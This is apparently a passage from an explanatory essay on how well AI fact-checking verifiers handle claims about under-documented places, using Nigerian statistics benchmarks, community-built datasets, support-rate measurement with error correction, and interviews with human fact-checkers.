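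Official statistics offer a bigger opportunity. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about Nigerian statistics, such as the fertility rate, and the equivalent questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. Without retrieval, the models averaged 20% in English for Nigeria and about 50% for each of the other two countries.

Language affected accuracy less than country did. Accuracy on the Nigerian questions was 9 points lower in Yoruba than in English. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed average accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, so the models mostly didn't know the figures in any language.

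A verifier should be able to look up these figures, because they are public. A single survey report contains the answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions, so adding it to a collection could make most of the test answerable. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, they used a program to fetch the statistics from the databases of the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys. The best model they tested answered only 26% of these statistical questions correctly. Access to the databases should raise that score substantially, but the team didn't test this.

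Official sources sometimes disagree, for example because two surveys measure the same thing differently. Afolabi and colleagues therefore chose one source for each statistic, but a verifier that used a different source could reject a correct figure.

Models can also misreport a number they have been given. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the example of a model reporting Philippine economic growth in 2024 as 6% when the World Bank's figure is 5.7%. An ordinary program can compare two numbers more reliably than a language model, as long as the developer decides how much rounding to allow.

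However, national statistics rarely cover a town of 6,000 people, and they don't record a mayor's former job. An election authority's list of mayors would be more useful than any survey for checking claims about Mamani.

### Collections that communities build

Residents can write down what no newspaper or statistical office has recorded. *Empowering Local Communities Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that residents can help create good regional datasets, and that researchers can use these to test whether a model trained on general data works in a particular place. One such dataset was used to train a model to recognise mosquitoes for a local public health agency.

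The work takes a long time, and outsiders tend to underestimate it. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between community organisations and AI developers, found that the organisations supplied the data and the access to local people that projects depended on. The organisations also cleaned data and wrote reports, which their technology partners did not always see.

*AfrIFact*, the collection in ten African languages by Azime and colleagues, is a good example of how to organise such work. The team recruited native speakers through an African AI community, paid them under signed contracts and let them skip documents they found unsuitable. Lacuna Fund and Google.org supported the project.

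The collection has measurably improved how well a model reads evidence, but it adds few new facts to the record because its claims come from articles that were already public. Training the open model AfriqueQwen-14B on about 2,300 of the claims raised its average accuracy in the African languages from 34% to 60% on health, and from 35% to 50% on culture and news. But on health the same model had done better with just three solved examples in its prompt, so the collection may be more valuable for testing verifiers than for training them.

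Collections that do add new facts raise harder questions about consent. If residents record that Mamani used to be a nurse, they publish personal information about a named woman, and she should have a say in that. A community may want the world to know its founding story but not where its medicinal plants grow. Once the text is on the open web, companies can copy it and train commercial models on it.

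The community could instead keep control of the collection and let approved verifiers query it. That would protect the owners better, but outsiders would find it harder to check the evidence behind a verdict. Before collecting starts, contributors need to settle who owns the records, who may use them and who can withdraw them, since nobody can reliably withdraw a text after others have copied it.

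### Measuring the support rate for each place

Any of these remedies could work for one town and fail for the next, so a developer has to measure the result. Suppose local experts supply 100 claims about Mamani's town that they know to be true. They should write these from their own knowledge or pick them from chatbot answers, because claims taken from web pages would hide the gaps in the web. The verifier checks all 100 and supports 40, which gives a support rate of 0.40. The margin of error is

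$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100}} \approx 0.10$$

so the true rate is probably between 0.30 and 0.50. The verifier failed to support 60 claims, and all 60 were true.

The experts then supply 100 false claims, ideally real chatbot mistakes. If the verifier supports 5 of them, its false support rate is 0.05. This rate and the support rate match those in the earlier invented example, in which 85% of the rejected claims about the town were true. That figure stays between about 83% and 87% across the support rate's margin of error, so even this small test shows that an "unsupported" flag is nearly useless as a sign of error.

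A developer can also use the two rates to correct the chatbot's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 for estimating a true rate from imperfect judgments. If the verifier supports a share $v$ of the chatbot's claims, the estimated share of true claims is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{v - f}{s - f}$$

where $s$ is the support rate and $f$ the false support rate. Say the verifier supports 86% of the claims about a well-documented city, where $s$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.05, and 36.5% of those about the town. The corrected score is 90% in both cases, so the chatbot is equally accurate about the two places.

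The correction works only if $s$ and $f$ are measured for the place being scored. If the developer measured them for the city and applied them to the town, the town's corrected score would be 35%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar problem when comparing two models on biology questions. For one judge, the difference between $s$ and $f$ was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same rates for both models could make the better one look worse.

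Fiedler also warns that the corrected score becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close, because the formula divides by their difference. This affects under-documented places because their support rates are low. With 1,000 chatbot claims and 100 true and 100 false test claims for each place, Lee and colleagues' method gives a range of about 86% to 96% for the city and 65% to 100% for the town. Almost all of the town's uncertainty comes from its support rate, so the experts should spend any extra time on true claims. For cases like this, Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten claims of each kind first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

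An average over all places would hide these differences. If 5% of a chatbot's claims concern places like Mamani's town and the rest concern places like the city, the overall support rate is 92%. Developers should report both rates by region and, where they can, separately for large and small places within each region.

*MAPLE* (2026) shows how to balance a test by country. It has 1,100 questions for each of 17 countries, on topics such as local institutions, education and sport. Three annotators accepted 96 of 100 sampled questions. However, every answer needs a source in English-language news. A similar test could compare how well verifiers find published evidence for different countries, but only local experts can show how often none exists.

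If an expert takes five minutes per claim and earns $50 an hour, checking 200 claims about one town costs about $830. Testing 10,000 towns this way would cost over $8 million, so developers would have to test a sample of towns in each country and assume that similar towns have similar rates.

### What human fact-checkers do when nothing is published

A person can check an unrecorded fact by asking somebody who knows. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers, including people in Argentina, India, Nigeria, Poland, Ukraine and Zimbabwe. The fact-checkers look for primary sources such as court documents, raw data or the person who first made the claim. When the information isn't available, they contact officials or academics. A Ukrainian journalist, for example, asked environmental experts whether a number was realistic.

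Sometimes that fails too, and three of the ten said they had abandoned claims for lack of information. Others publish an "unverifiable" verdict, because readers benefit from knowing that a popular belief has no good data behind it. The Nigerian participant lays out whatever evidence exists and lets readers decide. The sample is small and the interviews were all in English, but they show that professionals treat missing evidence as a reason to enquire further or report uncertainty, rather than as proof that a claim is false.

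A fact-checker could phone the town hall or the clinic in Mamani's town. Publishing the answer, with a note of who gave it and when, would also create a page that later verifiers could find. But the fact-checkers in the study want readers to be able to repeat every step, which is harder when the evidence is a phone call. An official may also have reasons to give a false answer.

AI tools help these fact-checkers less than they help colleagues who work in English. Five of the ten said many tools were less reliable in languages other than English or with non-Western accents. The Nigerian journalist found that most tools couldn't process his accent, while an Argentine fact-checker praised a transcription tool that Argentinians had developed. In 2024 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reported that generative AI was already useful to fact-checkers, but less so in small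 languages and outside the West.

The bigger limit is the number of people. Warren and colleagues cite a count of 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries in May 2024. They report that many lack money and that the total fell that year. In the earlier invented example, 605 of 1,000 claims about the town came back as "insufficient evidence". The world's fact-checkers together publish an estimated 300 checks a day, so they would need about two days to check those claims. A well-informed resident who needed five minutes per claim would take about 50 hours.

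People can therefore check only a selection. During Nigeria's 2023 elections, Africa Check used AI tools to screen more than 40,000 claims a day from over 80 media sources, and people examined a small fraction of them. A chatbot developer could also select claims, for example by sending human reviewers those that could affect someone's health or reputation and marking the rest as unconfirmed.

Local checks also need funding, and the grants that have paid for much of the work so far can end. The Nigerian journalist said his organisation couldn't afford the paid versions of some monitoring tools. AI companies have the most obvious reason to pay for local checks, since they sell the answers being checked and may train on the checkers' verdicts. They would need to let the checkers publish unfavourable results, or the checks would lose much of their value.

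### Will better models and search close the gap?

Better search may fix many of the remaining errors, because models do very well once they have the right page. In the New York University study, region hardly affected accuracy when models received the article that settled the claim. For some subjects, there is also plenty to find. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found at least one page of possible evidence, from an approved list of websites, for all but two of 1,913 claims taken from AI answers to questions in Japanese. Such a page may not settle the claim, however, and annotators ended up using only 7% of the pages.

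The African statistics also support this side. Models did badly on figures that anyone can download, so this part of the gap comes from not looking them up. A model with the right tools could close it.

The same study, however, gives little reason to expect that training alone will close the gap. The three strongest models scored 66% to 79% on the British and American questions, but no model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language. Those three models still scored about twice as well on the Nigerian questions in English as two small models adapted to Nigerian languages, so Afolabi and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that scale doesn't help.

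In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-7B, through its training and found that how often a fact appeared in the training text was the main influence on whether the model learned it. The model did recall some rare facts in languages other than English, but even a bigger model can't learn a fact that is missing from its data.

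By the same guesses for Mamani's town, even perfect access, search and reading would let the verifier confirm only 50% of true claims, up from 25%, because nobody has written down the other half. Better technology could raise this limit only by creating new records, for example by transcribing local radio broadcasts or telephoning the town hall. Both still depend on local people who are willing to share what they know.

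Better search can probably help a verifier check claims about national statistics and events that made the news, but probably not claims about much of what happens in small towns. Researchers don't yet know how many of a verifier's failures are of each kind, but they could find out by tracing the true claims it failed to support. Suppose a verifier supports 40 of 100 true claims, and a local librarian finds 20 of the other 60 on public web pages, 10 in paper records and 30 nowhere. Better search could then raise the support rate from 40% to 60% at most, and digitising the paper records could raise it to 70%. Somebody would have to write down the remaining facts before a verifier could support those claims.
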